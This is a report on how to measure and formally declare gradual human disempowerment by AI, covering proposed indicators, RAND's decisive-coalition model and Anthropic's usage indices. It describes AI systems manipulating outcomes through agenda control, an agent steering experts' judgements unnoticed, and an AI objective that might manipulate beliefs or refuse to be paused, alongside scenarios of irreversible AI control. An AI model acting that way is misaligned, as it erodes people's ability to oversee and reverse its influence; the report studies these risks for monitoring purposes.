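# Indicators and Declaration Criteria for International Review of Gradual AI Disempowerment

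## Gradual disempowerment and the first proposals to measure it

Gradual disempowerment is a slow, possibly irreversible loss of human influence over society's main systems (the economy, the state, culture) as AI replaces human participation in them. The term dates from January 2025. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, contrasted it with the abrupt takeover described in most earlier writing on AI catastrophe, in which one very capable system, or several acting together, escape control and seize power. In their account, companies, ministries and households hand over one task after another because AI does it better or more cheaply, and people eventually find that they have lost control without anyone having seized it. The argument also appeared as a position paper at ICML, a major machine-learning conference, under the title *Humanity Faces Existential Risk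 from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). By October 2026 it had reached American network news, in CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* (2026).

Gradual disempowerment has no moment of crisis, which makes it hard for international institutions to handle because they mostly respond to events. A body such as the United Nations' scientific panel on AI could hardly announce, on the basis of an argument alone, that people are losing control of their societies. It would need a measure to track over the years and some agreement about which levels are bad, and neither exists yet. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that decreases in human control may be too subtle for anyone to detect before humans have ceded authority. It adds that even within military AI, the concept still lacks a formal framework that clearly defines it.

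### Why institutions serve people, and why they might stop

Large institutions currently serve people fairly well, although nothing guarantees that they will. Kulveit and colleagues give two reasons. People control institutions deliberately, for instance by voting and choosing what to buy, and institutions cannot run without people. A firm depends on workers and customers, a government on taxpayers, soldiers, officials and a degree of consent, and a broadcaster on an audience's attention. A ruler who starves or terrorises the population loses output and revenue. Nobody designed this dependence as a safeguard, and because it has always been present, it is hard to know how much it contributes to keeping institutions serving people.

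David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and one of the co-authors, thinks people are protected mainly by being needed. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," he told 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice nonprofit. He thinks Western states have treated their citizens well for two or three centuries because freedom and private property were the most effective way to grow their economies. He cites North Korea to show that people's deliberate efforts to control a government achieve little when it can ignore them.

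AI could remove this dependence. Workers receive about 60% of US GDP, and most people get both their income and their leverage from their work. If machines do the same work for less money, people lose both. Duvenaud accepts economists' standard argument that, under comparative advantage, there is always some wage at which it is profitable to employ a person, however good the machines are, but he doubts that it will apply. Hiring someone has costs besides the wage (supervision, delay, mistakes that others must fix), and past some point those costs exceed the value of the person's work. Employers don't hire twelve-year-olds, for example, even at a dollar an hour. He expects that putting a human surgeon in charge of an operation will one day look similarly irresponsible. Managers' good intentions offer little protection, because those who keep people on will lose business to those who don't.

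A government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to keep its citizens educated, healthy or represented, and may even have reason to do the opposite. Duvenaud imagines a population that lives on a universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone. In this scenario, people can get richer only by pressing the government for a larger payment, so politics turns into full-time activism with very high stakes. Governments that find ways to shut their citizens out then become more stable than governments that listen to them.

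The strangest part of the argument, which Duvenaud credits to Kulveit, concerns culture. In the past, groups whose customs harmed them tended to die out or adopt someone else's. His extreme case is the Cathars, a Christian sect that rejected both violence and sex and no longer exists. This selection kept culture compatible with living and working. Once machines write much of what people read, talk with them for hours a day and also do the work, ideas that harm the people who hold them could spread widely without any economic penalty.

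The three worries form one argument because people normally use one system to repair another. Voters who lose their jobs can demand laws to protect employment. But by then the companies that gain from automation have more money to shape both the law and public opinion, and success there makes them richer still. A state with great influence over what people see can make it harder for them to organise. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect losses of human influence in the economy, culture and the state to reinforce one another. They regard the outcome as a possible existential catastrophe, since people without influence might eventually be unable to secure even the resources they live on.

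All this could happen with AI systems that do exactly what their operators want. Duvenaud's biggest reason for hope is that such systems would also warn everyone, but he gives two reasons for doubt. First, people often see a disaster coming and fail to coordinate against it. He cites the founders of the leading AI companies, who agreed that AI was an existential risk and responded by starting rival laboratories. Second, governments may refuse to let citizens have an AI that is good at organising against the government. These points don't show that disempowerment is likely, but they do show that solving the technical problem of alignment would not rule it out.

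### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people's share of influence shrinks, though they may be richer, better entertained and better governed than before. In absolute disempowerment, people cannot secure what they need, or cannot change the arrangement that denies it to them.

In the economy, disempowerment is relative when incomes rise but AI systems direct most investment, too fast and in too much detail for anyone to follow. It is absolute when people can no longer afford land or energy because AI-run businesses outbid them. In culture, the relative form has people enjoying films and friendships that come mostly from machines, and the absolute form has them living in a culture that works against their interests. In government, the relative form is a state that improves its services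 while officials rely on AI to draft and enforce the law, and the absolute form is a state that stops responding to citizens altogether.

People can suffer a large relative loss and still gain in absolute terms. Human income is total output multiplied by the human share of it, so if output grows tenfold while the human share falls from 100% to 30%, people have three times what they had before. Their income rises whenever output grows by a larger factor than their share shrinks, here 10 against 3.3. But a higher income may not help them get things whose supply is fixed. In an auction for a fixed stock of farmland, a tripled income is little help if rival bidders who used to have nothing now have more than twice as much as all people together. Political influence is scarce in the same way, because one party's larger say over a decision means a smaller say for another. Relative loss can therefore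 turn into absolute loss, and anyone measuring disempowerment has to specify which of the two they are measuring.

### From a worry to a formal finding

The rest of this report uses five terms, illustrated here with a town's reservoir. An indicator is a quantity that someone measures repeatedly in the same way as a sign of something they cannot measure directly. For example, an engineer reads the water depth at the same gauge each Monday to help judge whether the taps will still run in September. The baseline is the earlier or normal value used for comparison, such as the average depth for that week over the past twenty years. A threshold is a value, fixed in advance, at which the meaning of the indicator or the required response changes, such as 60% of the baseline. Periodic review is a scheduled assessment of the same indicators whether or not anything dramatic has happened, such as a monthly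 meeting held even when it has been raining. A declaration is a formal finding by an authorised body that a defined condition exists, with stated consequences. For example, once the water authority declares a drought, nobody may use a hosepipe.

The 2025 paper supplies mainly indicators. Decades of national accounts give it a baseline for labour's share of income. It sets no thresholds and leaves to future research the search for tipping points beyond which human influence is critically compromised. It also does not propose a body to make declarations, which is reasonable for a paper meant to introduce the problem.

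Even the baseline is hard to choose. *Ten different ways of thinking about gradual disempowerment*, a post written about a year later by one of the paper's co-authors, says that the concept is still not entirely clear in the co-author's own mind. The paper both introduced the concept and argued that it could end in catastrophe, and the post says that the co-author and the wider discussion have somewhat jumbled the two together. The post adds that one could see the process already at work in advertising, corporate media and money in politics, which leaves it unclear how far back the baseline should go. A baseline of 2022, just before chatbots came into general use, would treat all of that as normal, while a baseline of 1950 would attribute to AI many changes it did not cause.

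### The 2025 list of measures

Kulveit and colleagues sort their proposed measures by economy, culture and politics. They name the quantities but don't say how to count them, so the middle column below gives the most natural reading of each.

| Measure | What it would count | Has anyone collected it? |
|---|---|---|
| Labour's share of GDP | Wages and benefits as a part of national output | Yes, for decades |
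| Major corporate decisions made by AI | Decisions above a fixed size, sorted by whether a person or an AI system settled them | No |
| Unsupervised AI spending | Money that AI systems commit without a person approving the purchase | No official series |
| AI's share of widely consumed content | Songs, articles or videos made mainly by AI, among those that many people actually see | In part, for single platforms and samples of the web |
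| Human–AI relationships | How many people have a close attachment to an AI system, and how close | In part, through surveys and chat records |
| Complexity of legislation | Length, cross-references or reading difficulty of laws | Yes, by legal scholars with other questions in mind |
| AI's role in law and policy | Laws, rulings and policies that AI systems helped to write or decide | In scattered form, such as public registers of government AI systems |

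The last column is discouraging. The quantities with long records, labour's share and the complexity of law, also change for reasons unrelated to AI. Globalisation and weaker unions can lower labour's share, and legislators wrote complex statutes long before they had software to help draft them. The measures that would track control most directly, those of corporate decisions and unsupervised spending, have no proper record.

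This is partly because they are hard to define. Suppose an AI system sifts four hundred possible acquisitions and gives the board three, and the board picks one. A survey would record a human decision, even though the system eliminated 397 options that no director saw. Spending is easier to trace, but "unsupervised" could mean that nobody approved the payment, nobody approved the budget, or nobody would have noticed, and each reading would give a different total. Content also has to be weighted. A count that included millions of machine-made songs nobody plays would be a poor guide to culture, which is presumably why the measure refers to what people widely consume.

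Raymond Douglas, the paper's second-listed author, treats nearly all of this as unfinished. In *Gradual Disempowerment: Concrete Research Projects* (2025), he asks which features of the world are relevant indicators, how to measure and forecast them, and how to assemble a representative set while accounting for important things that cannot be measured. He called this the project he most wished he could do himself, and said he was making no effort to do it. Two of his warnings apply to any official use of such indicators. The first is Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to become less informative once people aim at it. For example, a firm that must report AI decisions can always have someone click "approve". The second is that governments, which would have to act on the indicators, may themselves have reasons to reduce human influence.

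Volunteers have started *Tracking AI Influence*, a public web dashboard inspired by the paper, to gather metrics of AI's influence over important functions of society and display them beside recent news. Having these in one place is useful, but the dashboard is far from a periodic review, which would need fixed methods and someone responsible for continuing it. It also tracks AI's influence, although the quantity to measure is the influence people still have. Some later work comes closer to measuring that. RAND's *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* proposes tracking the human make-up of decisive coalitions, the groups whose agreement is enough to settle a collective decision. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million AI conversations for signs of disempowerment in individual users. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models,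 describes this work as a first step toward measurement.

### Adoption is not disempowerment

Most of the measures on the list count how much people use AI, which may be the wrong thing to count. A short forum post, *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, makes this objection using the example of programming. If everyone used AI to write all of their code, they would not necessarily have lost power in any important sense, and many would regard it as a gain. A shopkeeper who could never afford a programmer, for example, has more control over her business if AI gives her a working stock-control system in an afternoon. Adoption statistics would not distinguish her from a software company whose engineers no longer understand the code they ship.

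The first item on Kulveit and colleagues' research agenda is to distinguish beneficial augmentation of human abilities from harmful displacement of human influence. Their list of measures does not make this distinction, so a body that reported only those measures would be reporting the spread of AI.

The forum post suggests ways to supplement adoption figures. Researchers could interview people who use AI in a given sector, or ask users whether they feel disempowered. They could also test for rubber-stamping by giving supervisors cases that they ought to reject. Self-report looks the weakest of these methods, because a survey taken too early would be falsely reassuring. Anthropic found that users tend to rate potentially disempowering exchanges favourably at the time, and poorly once they appear to have acted on the results.

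The post also suggests asking how well people can predict what a system will do. It argues that an artist is empowered when she can carry out a particular vision, whereas prompting current image generators is closer to choosing from whatever they produce. The closest item on the 2025 list is the complexity of legislation, because a citizen who can't understand a law can't foresee its effects, whoever drafted it.

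There are also mathematical definitions of power. The best known is empowerment, which Klyubin and colleagues published in 2005. It is the largest amount of information, in bits, that an agent's choice of action can carry about what the agent will later observe. Someone with a remote control whose eight buttons reliably produce eight different results has log₂ 8, or 3 bits. If all the buttons do the same thing, the figure is zero. The formula does not include whether the agent knows what its actions will do, so a person who has no idea what any of the eight buttons do still has 3 bits. The forum post makes the same point with a remote control for the entire universe, which would hardly empower anyone if its buttons had no labels.

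*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) develops a different metric, based on people's capability to attain their goals, for AI systems to use in their own decisions. The paper reports that an AI system pursuing this metric might still manipulate people's beliefs or sometimes refuse to be paused. The metric also omits each person's ability to influence other people's power. That gap may be tolerable for a household robot, but for elections, strikes and courts it excludes most of what gradual disempowerment is about, so the formal work cannot yet supply the missing indicator.

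### Who is harmed by a smaller share

Even if a good measure showed people losing influence relative to AI, they might not be worse off. Britain's aristocracy lost most of its relative power during and after industrialisation, without much bloodshed, and few people now regard this as a disaster, even for the aristocrats. Douglas lists this case among the historical parallels worth studying. He also records the counterargument that total prosperity will grow faster than the human share of it shrinks. If total wealth grew tenfold while the human share fell to 30%, for example, people would still be richer than before.

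Tom Davidson (2025), in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, objects on economic grounds. He grants that people will stop earning wages, but argues that some will still own capital and that, if AI systems earn nothing, all income will go to human owners. Even if AI systems did earn income, governments could tax it at more than half. He also thinks that handing decisions to well-aligned AI might be an excellent idea, given how selfish and incompetent people can be, and that refusing could be a grave mistake. He does fear that a small group of owners and officials will keep their power while everyone else loses it. He guesses that all of humanity losing power despite AI being technically aligned is about ten times less likely than either this extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

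In Davidson's scenario, a few thousand people come to own everything while the human share of income stays at 100%, so an index of "human influence" would show nothing wrong. An indicator therefore has to track which humans hold the influence, or it will miss the danger he considers more likely.

The best answer to the objection from relative power is that people may be unable to recover the influence they lose. The aristocrats gave way to other people who relied on the same laws, and they kept their property and legal rights. Douglas expects that property rights will not hold by default once AI does the work, and he criticizes many economic models for taking them as given. If he is right, people with a comfortable minority share will keep it only as long as someone else chooses to respect it, and without influence they can do little if that choice changes. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*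 (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines disempowerment as permanent when no realistic means of restoring influence remain, which it says is possible even amid material prosperity. Delegation alone does not meet this definition, since people may still hold effective decision rights, have replacements available and keep institutions that can revise the arrangement.

Davidson also replies to this, arguing that a slow problem leaves time to respond as it emerges, with more knowledge than anyone has today and powerful AI to help. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, also expects resistance, on sociological grounds. In his view, the gradual scenarios contain only feedback that makes things worse. They show a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, whereas real societies notice what is happening to them and fight over it. He adds that descriptions can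 help to create what they describe, as when a rumour of insolvency ruins a sound bank. A published index of disempowerment might help to bring disempowerment about, or it might provoke a backlash that prevents it.

These points are reasons to monitor the scenario rather than treat it as a forecast. A society can respond to a slow problem only if it notices the problem while it still has the means to respond. According to the mutual-reinforcement argument, those means will wear away, and none of the measures on the 2025 list tests for them directly. A court that takes AI advice in every case may be in no danger if its judges are still able, and entitled, to decide cases without it. Another court might use AI in only a tenth of its cases and already be unable to stop, if no judge can now follow those cases unaided.

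## RAND's model of who holds decisive votes

In April 2026 RAND, a nonprofit research organisation in California, published a model by the mathematician Alvin Moon and the policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux that tries to measure people's power over decisions directly. Moon and Boudreaux ask whose agreement is enough to settle a decision, rather than how much people use AI. They use social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn their members' preferences into one decision.

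### Counting the groups that can win

A coalition is decisive if it can settle a decision whatever everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is minimal if it would stop being decisive when any one member left. On a committee of five that decides by majority, any three or more members form a decisive coalition. That makes sixteen decisive coalitions (ten groups of three, five groups of four and the full committee), but only the ten groups of three are minimal.

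RAND proposes three metrics. The distribution of decisive coalitions describes which groups can settle decisions and how widely that ability is spread. The size of minimal coalitions is the number of members a group needs to win. The composition of minimal coalitions is their mix of humans and AI systems.

The table below shows a hypothetical committee in which AI systems replace the five human members one at a time. Each system has its own vote.

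| AI seats | Decisive coalitions: all human / mixed / all AI | Size of minimal coalitions | Minimal coalitions: all human / mixed / all AI | Fewest humans in a minimal coalition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 / 0 / 0 | 3 | 10 / 0 / 0 | 3 |
| 1 | 5 / 11 / 0 | 3 | 4 / 6 / 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 / 15 / 0 | 3 | 1 / 9 / 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 / 15 / 1 | 3 | 0 / 9 / 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 / 11 / 5 | 3 | 0 / 6 / 4 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 / 0 / 16 | 3 | 0 / 0 / 10 | 0 |

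The size column never changes because a majority of five is always three, so the composition of the minimal coalitions is much more informative. With two AI seats, every minimal coalition includes at least one human, so the AI systems cannot decide anything by themselves. The three humans can still outvote them if all three agree. With three AI seats, the AI systems can form a majority by themselves, and the two remaining humans need an AI system's vote to win.

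RAND hopes that the metrics will help monitors notice when erosion speeds up. In this example, whether they do depends on which coalitions the monitors count. The number of all-human trios falls from ten to four with the first AI seat, while the number of all-AI trios stays at zero until the third seat and then climbs to one, four and ten. At two AI seats, the loss looks nearly complete by the first count and not yet begun by the second. Anyone setting a threshold for these metrics would have to choose between the two counts, and a government that wanted to avoid an alarm would prefer to count all-AI trios.

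The table also assumes that the AI systems vote independently, which is doubtful if they are copies of one model. Two copies that always vote together need only one human vote to win. If each of the three humans were equally likely to vote either way, the pair would win seven votes in eight. Three such copies would win every vote, although the table still shows humans in nine of the ten minimal coalitions.

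### Removing people and adding AI

RAND describes three pathways by which people lose agency. One is human disenfranchisement, in which fewer people take part in decisions. Suppose two of the five human members leave and nobody replaces them. Any two of the remaining three now form a majority, so the minimal coalitions shrink from three members to two, and their number falls from ten to three. The coalitions' composition is still entirely human, and would be even if one person decided everything. The size metric reflects this narrowing of control and the composition metric does not, which makes size relevant to Davidson's worry about a few people gaining control.

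In AI enfranchisement, AI systems gain deciding power of their own. This has already happened, at least formally. Samruk-Kazyna's *First in the Region* (2025) announced that SKAI, an AI system, was an independent voting member of the board of Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund. SKAI analyses the fund's documents and the board's decisions since 2008. Marabai's *Your country’s sovereign wealth fund, decided by a machine?* (2025) reported that its votes would cover strategic and financial decisions. Samruk-Kazyna's *Olzhas Bektenov to Hold a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2025) reported that SKAI attended its first board meeting that October, which was chaired by the prime minister and had the fund's results for the previous nine months on the agenda.

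The board had seven members in April 2025, according to the Kazakhstan Stock Exchange (KASE) notice *Composition of Board of Directors of SWF Samruk-Kazyna changed* (2025). Suppose that SKAI became an eighth member with an equal vote, and that the board acts by a majority of all its members. With seven members, any four directors can decide a matter, which gives 35 minimal coalitions. With eight, it takes five, which gives 56 minimal coalitions, of which 21 are all human and 35 consist of SKAI and four humans. The human directors lose little, because nothing passes without at least four of them and any five can outvote SKAI.

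A count of seats leaves out two things in this case. First, the fund's single shareholder elected a new director in April 2025 by its own decision and could presumably remove SKAI the same way, so the coalition that decides who sits on the board is outside it. Second, whoever writes SKAI's instructions may in effect control its vote. If the fund's own management writes them, the seat shifts power from some people to others, but the composition metric would count it as power for an AI.

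### When humans keep every vote

The remaining pathway is agenda control, in which AI selects the options that reach the people who vote, as with the board that saw only three of four hundred possible acquisitions. *The autonomy paradox* (2026), a World Economic Forum essay by the company executive Tony Bader, describes everyday cases in which a recruiter reviews a shortlist, a credit officer studies a risk score, and a procurement director sees a ranked list of suppliers.

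None of the three metrics changes in such cases. A committee of five humans that chooses from an AI shortlist has the same ten minimal coalitions of three, all human, as it had before it used AI, even if the AI leaves the best option off the shortlist.

An AI system can control the outcome of a vote without hiding anything. Suppose that a five-member committee must choose a site for a hospital, A, B or C, by voting on two sites at a time, and that an AI system sets the order of the votes. Two members rank the sites A, B, C from best to worst, two rank them B, C, A, and one ranks them C, A, B. A majority therefore prefers A to B (3–2), B to C (4–1) and C to A (3–2). If the committee first compares B with C, B wins and then loses to A. If it starts with A and C, C wins and then loses to B, and if it starts with A and B, A wins and then loses to C. As long as the members vote for what they prefer,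 the AI system can get any of the three sites chosen by setting the order. The coalition metrics are the same in all three cases.

Treating the choice of options, or of their order, as a separate decision can repair the model. The AI system is a decisive coalition of one for that decision, and the composition metric would show that the coalition includes no human. But this works only if somebody notices that a selection took place. In RAND's 2026 interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?*, Boudreaux calls agenda control the most subtle of the mechanisms and "practically invisible", because people don't know about options that the AI has excluded. If the committee can ask for the full list or add a site of its own, and sometimes does, the AI system's selection is closer to advice.

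RAND recommends separate evaluations of whether AI systems influence which options reach human decision-makers. For instance, an evaluator could give a system a list that includes several options known to be good and record which ones it forwards. This test would be useful, but it would measure something different from the coalition counts.

Advice can also move decisions when people see every option and control the order. *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, reports a randomised trial with 50 analysts who work on cause and effect in data. Each analysed a dataset with an AI coding agent and then recommended whether to expand or discontinue a policy. At four points in the analysis, and again for the final recommendation, there were two defensible options, and without the analysts' knowledge, a coin flip determined which one the agent would favour. Anthropic's summary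 of the trial, *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), identifies the agent as Claude Code.

On the four analytical choices, the analysts followed the agent's preference 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The agent's direct effect on the final recommendation was smaller, at 17 percentage points, and could have been due to chance. But its preferences on the four earlier choices alone correctly predicted 82% of the final recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common answer. This last analysis was exploratory, so it deserves less weight than the 86% result.

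Each analyst was a decisive coalition of one, so RAND's metrics would have shown full human control throughout. Both options were reasonable, so an analyst with no strong view gave up little by accepting a suggestion, which probably explains part of the result. It doesn't explain why the agent's preference raised by 53 percentage points the rate at which analysts abandoned a side they had already taken. They may have found its arguments convincing, as people often do with a good colleague. Asking them would not settle whether they did, because 77% repeated the agent's talking points when they justified their choices, and only 15% mentioned the agent.

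### The end state

Moon and Boudreaux formally describe an end state of the process in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. Only that coalition can ever win, whereas on an ordinary majority committee many different groups can win, so someone who loses one vote may win the next. Each member of the coalition has a veto because the coalition is minimal, and nobody outside it can affect any outcome. RAND offers this end state as a reference point that monitors can use to judge how far a society is from irreversible loss.

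Boudreaux gives three reasons to expect that people could not easily return from an end state in which AI systems are in control. First, the systems would have to agree to give power back. Second, people would depend on them and might no longer have the skills to take over. Third, removing AI from many decision-making structures would be costly and complex. Only the first reason follows from the voting model. The other two are empirical claims, and either problem could arise long before the end state.

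Systems other than AI can also be hard to vote out of power. In *Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions*, Gafni (2025) studies groups that use their current voting method to decide whether to replace it. A method is self-maintaining if no other method can win such a vote. One-person rule is the simplest case, because a ruler who wants to keep deciding wins every vote on changing the method.

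If the members of the illustrative committee vote on who may sit on it, the humans lose control of its membership when AI systems take a third seat, well before the end state. Three humans can expel two AI systems, but two humans facing three AI systems need one of those systems to vote for an expulsion. With three AI seats, nine of the ten minimal coalitions still include a human. An outside body with the power to dissolve the committee could still reverse the change.

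The end state is also an unreliable warning sign if monitors ignore who belongs to the coalitions. A twelve-person jury that must be unanimous has exactly one minimal coalition, all twelve jurors, so it meets the formal description with no AI involved. Five independent AI systems that vote by majority have ten minimal coalitions and don't meet it, although no human has a vote. Counting all decisive coalitions doesn't help either. A five-member committee that votes by majority has sixteen, and so does a five-member committee where one member decides everything alone, because that member wins with any combination of the other four.

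Sienicki and Sienicki represent the influence people have at a given time as a number from 0 (no meaningful agency) to 1 (strong influence), and they treat the permanent loss of agency as a separate event with its own probability. Coalition metrics could help estimate people's current influence, but estimating the chance that they will never regain lost influence takes other evidence.

### Participation thresholds and agency audits

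RAND recommends that policymakers consider requiring a minimum human presence in decisive coalitions in high-stakes domains such as democratic governance, military applications and critical infrastructure. The minimum would depend on what each domain needs for its decisions to be legitimate and reversible. RAND also suggests that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology could add coalition composition to the dimensions of AI risk it measures.

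Requiring a human in every decisive coalition stops AI systems from acting alone, but it doesn't ensure that people can reverse course. Suppose that the committee of five needs four votes to act and that AI systems hold two of the seats. Every decisive coalition then includes at least two humans, but the three humans can't act without an AI system's vote, even to remove the AI systems. A good threshold would therefore also require at least one decisive coalition made up entirely of humans.

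A human vote also does not guarantee human judgement. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the presence of an overseer does not make oversight reliable. They write that developers and policymakers tell users to audit and double-check what AI agents produce, but that the tools for doing so are virtually absent. An officer who approves a strike after four seconds counts as much towards a participation threshold as one who spends an hour on it. Boudreaux would also track how much time people have to decide, how wide an AI system's authority is, and how often people override its recommendations. These trends would help to show whether people are exercising judgement when they vote.

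RAND's other safeguard is to test reversibility in advance, with organisations assessing whether they could restore human decision-making if the loss of agency accelerated. To do so, they would need to maintain the necessary expertise, institutional knowledge and means of deliberation. For example, a city that uses AI to allocate housing could have its officials allocate one month's homes without it. If the officials couldn't do it, the city would find out while it still had time to train people.

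In June 2026 Boudreaux said that RAND was developing "agency audits", which governments, companies and researchers could use to assess how each new AI model might affect human decision-making. He compared them to existing tests of whether a new model could contribute to cyberattacks or biological risks. RAND does not appear to have published an audit by early December 2026.

It is unclear how much an audit of a model could establish. One company may use a model to take minutes and another may give the same model a seat on its board, with very different effects on who can settle a decision. Tests of the model could show whether it withholds options or pushes its own preferences, but to count decisive coalitions, auditors would have to examine the institution that uses it.

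### The data the model needs

Applying the model to a decision requires knowing who takes part, what rule combines their views, who selected the options, and whether the AI systems involved act independently. Company boards, appeal courts, parliaments and central-bank committees can usually supply the list of members and the voting rule, but few other bodies can. When a hospital discharges a patient, a doctor signs the form, a nurse may object, a manager wants the bed freed, and an insurer's software has set the number of days the insurer will pay for. There is no written rule for how these combine. A researcher could try to infer one from past disagreements, but people who expect to lose an argument often don't start it, so few disagreements would be on record.

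Combining the results for a whole country would be harder still. A simple average would give a parish council the same weight as a central bank, and any other weighting requires a judgement about which decisions matter most. The results might also be misleading for the bodies with the best records, since a parliament of 400 people would appear entirely human even if every member asked the same chatbot how to vote.

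RAND's claim that the erosion of agency is measurable across domains therefore looks too strong. The metrics are exact for bodies with known members and written rules, but even for those bodies they leave out control of the agenda unless someone records it as a separate decision. RAND has not used the model to measure any country, so there is no national baseline from which to detect a decline.

A law could already apply the model more narrowly by forbidding any arrangement in which AI systems alone can form a decisive coalition, or in which humans alone cannot form one. Inspectors could check compliance by reading a body's rules. The law would cover boards, courts and military chains of command, but not most of the economy, where shops set prices and firms choose suppliers without voting.

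## AI's share of economic decisions

Where nobody votes, the obvious alternative to RAND's coalition counts is to estimate AI's share of economic decisions. Kulveit and colleagues list two versions of this measure, one for major corporate decisions and one for unsupervised AI spending. To compile either, a statistician would first have to settle what counts as one decision and how much weight to give it.

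### Count and value

Suppose a firm makes 1,000 purchases a year, worth $10 million in total. An AI system makes the decision on 950 small ones, such as printer toner and train tickets, worth $1 million altogether. People decide on the other 50, worth $9 million. AI's share of the firm's purchasing decisions is then 95% by count and 10% by value.

The two figures respond differently when the firm delegates more. If the AI system takes over ten of the large purchases, at their average price of $180,000, its share by count rises slightly to 96%, while its share by value rises sharply to 28%. Small, frequent decisions are usually the easiest to delegate, so the share by count can approach its maximum before the firm has delegated any important decisions. The share by count can also change without anyone gaining or losing control. For example, a firm that replaces its weekly toner order with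 an annual contract makes 51 fewer decisions a year.

Measuring by value depends less on how decisions are recorded, but financial trades would dominate the total. A program that buys and sells the same $1 million of shares a hundred times in a day makes $200 million of trades, twenty times what the firm above spends in a year. Price is also a poor guide to a decision's importance. An office that accepts a free trial may use that software for a decade, and a decision to reject a job applicant has no price.

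Neither figure shows who set the AI system's spending limits. If the finance director lets the system spend up to $5,000 at a time with approved suppliers, one human decision governs all 950 small purchases, and the director can reverse it at any time. A useful measure would therefore report both the number and value of decisions, separate purchases from hiring and lending, and record who can change the limits. No country publishes such a measure, and the closest substitutes are AI companies' records of what people ask their systems to do.

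### The Anthropic Economic Index

The Anthropic Economic Index is a series of reports on how people use Claude, with data going back to January 2025. It mainly covers use through Claude.ai, the chat product, and through the API (application programming interface), which businesses use to build Claude into their own software. The index's March report (Anthropic, 2026) used a sample of 1 million conversations from 5 to 12 February.

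Claude answers set questions about each anonymised transcript, and researchers see only the totals. In doing so, Claude matches each conversation to a task in O*NET, the US government's catalogue of the work done in each occupation, and assigns it to one of five types of interaction. In a "directive" conversation, the user hands over a task and Claude completes it with little back-and-forth. In a "feedback loop", the user mostly passes results back, such as error messages, until the task is finished. Anthropic counts both as automation. It counts the other three types as augmentation: refining a piece of work together, asking for an explanation, and asking Claude to check the user's work.

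Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Finds Businesses Are Mainly Using AI to Automate Work* (2025) highlighted the highest figure in the series, the 77% of business API use that showed automation patterns. Anthropic's January 2026 report, *Economic primitives*, added data from November 2025.

| Sample | Claude.ai | Business API |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 41% automation, 56% augmentation | No data yet |
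| August 2025 | 49% automation, 47% augmentation | 77% automation |
| November 2025 | 45% automation, 52% augmentation | Still mostly automation |
| February 2026 | Slightly more augmentation than in November | Much less automation than in November |

On Claude.ai, automation rose eight percentage points in seven months, then fell four in the next three. Anthropic thinks new features, including file creation and persistent memory, may have encouraged people to work with Claude more collaboratively. It still thinks the underlying trend is towards automation, but that the August figure exaggerated its speed. An authority with a threshold of 48% would have declared a problem in August 2025 and withdrawn the declaration by November, perhaps because of a product update.

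The fall in the API figure is harder to interpret because, by February 2026, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, accounted for a large share of the sampled API traffic. Claude Code splits one job into many small calls, and Anthropic reports that the index labels these as distinct tasks. This splitting could also have changed the automation share. For example, an accounts department might process 100 invoices in 100 calls, while an engineer spends an afternoon on one job that takes another 100 calls. If the classifier labels the engineer's calls as collaboration, automation makes up 50% of calls, although 100 of the 101 jobs were automated.

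Some of the API traffic comes close to economic decisions. Two kinds of work at least doubled their share between November and February: sales outreach, including research into which businesses are worth approaching, and automated trading, in which Claude monitors markets and proposes specific investments. But the index records nothing after Claude's answer. If Claude proposes buying a bond, the transcript may not show whether a trader considered the proposal for an hour, a program executed it at once, or everyone ignored it.

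### How much Claude decides

In its June 2026 report, Anthropic measured delegation more directly by rating AI autonomy from 1 ("none") to 5 ("extreme"). Translations and calculations score low because the request largely determines the answer, while websites, games and presentations score high because Claude has to choose among many acceptable results.

The score depends on the product as well as the task. In 26 of 31 kinds of output, Claude had more autonomy in Claude Code than in ordinary chat or Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. The average gap was 0.37 points. About two-thirds of it came from people delegating more when doing the same tasks, and the rest from a different mix of tasks. The contrast was clearest for blog posts, which took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in the median chat or Cowork conversation but a single human prompt in the median Claude Code session. Claude Code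 users more often choose Anthropic's most capable models, but the gap was still 0.26 points among sessions that used Sonnet, a mid-range model.

A firm that moves its writers from the chat window to an agent could therefore hand over many small choices without anyone deciding to. How much this matters depends on what the writers said in each round. In thirteen rounds, an author might argue over every paragraph or just ask repeatedly for a shorter post. A single prompt might contain three pages of careful instructions.

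Autonomy and automation can also move in opposite directions. Between November 2025 and February 2026, augmentation on Claude.ai rose slightly, which suggests more human involvement, but Anthropic also found that users were granting Claude slightly more autonomy. A monitoring body tracking both measures would have had to explain why one suggested more delegation and the other suggested less.

The scale is also a poor measure of consequences. A video game made for a nephew's birthday could score near the top, while a system that approves or refuses mortgages under a fixed rule would presumably score near the bottom even if no person ever looks at an application, because the rule leaves it little to choose.

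### Breaks in the series and missing decisions

Anthropic's earlier reports drew on seven-day samples, but for the June report it sampled some conversations every day. This is better because seasonal events can distort a one-week sample. On 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, tax questions were eight times as common as on an average day in May, so a sample from that week would have overstated their usual share. The earlier reports had a similar problem with coursework, which fell from 19% of Claude.ai conversations in November 2025 to 12% in February 2026, partly because students in some countries were on holiday.

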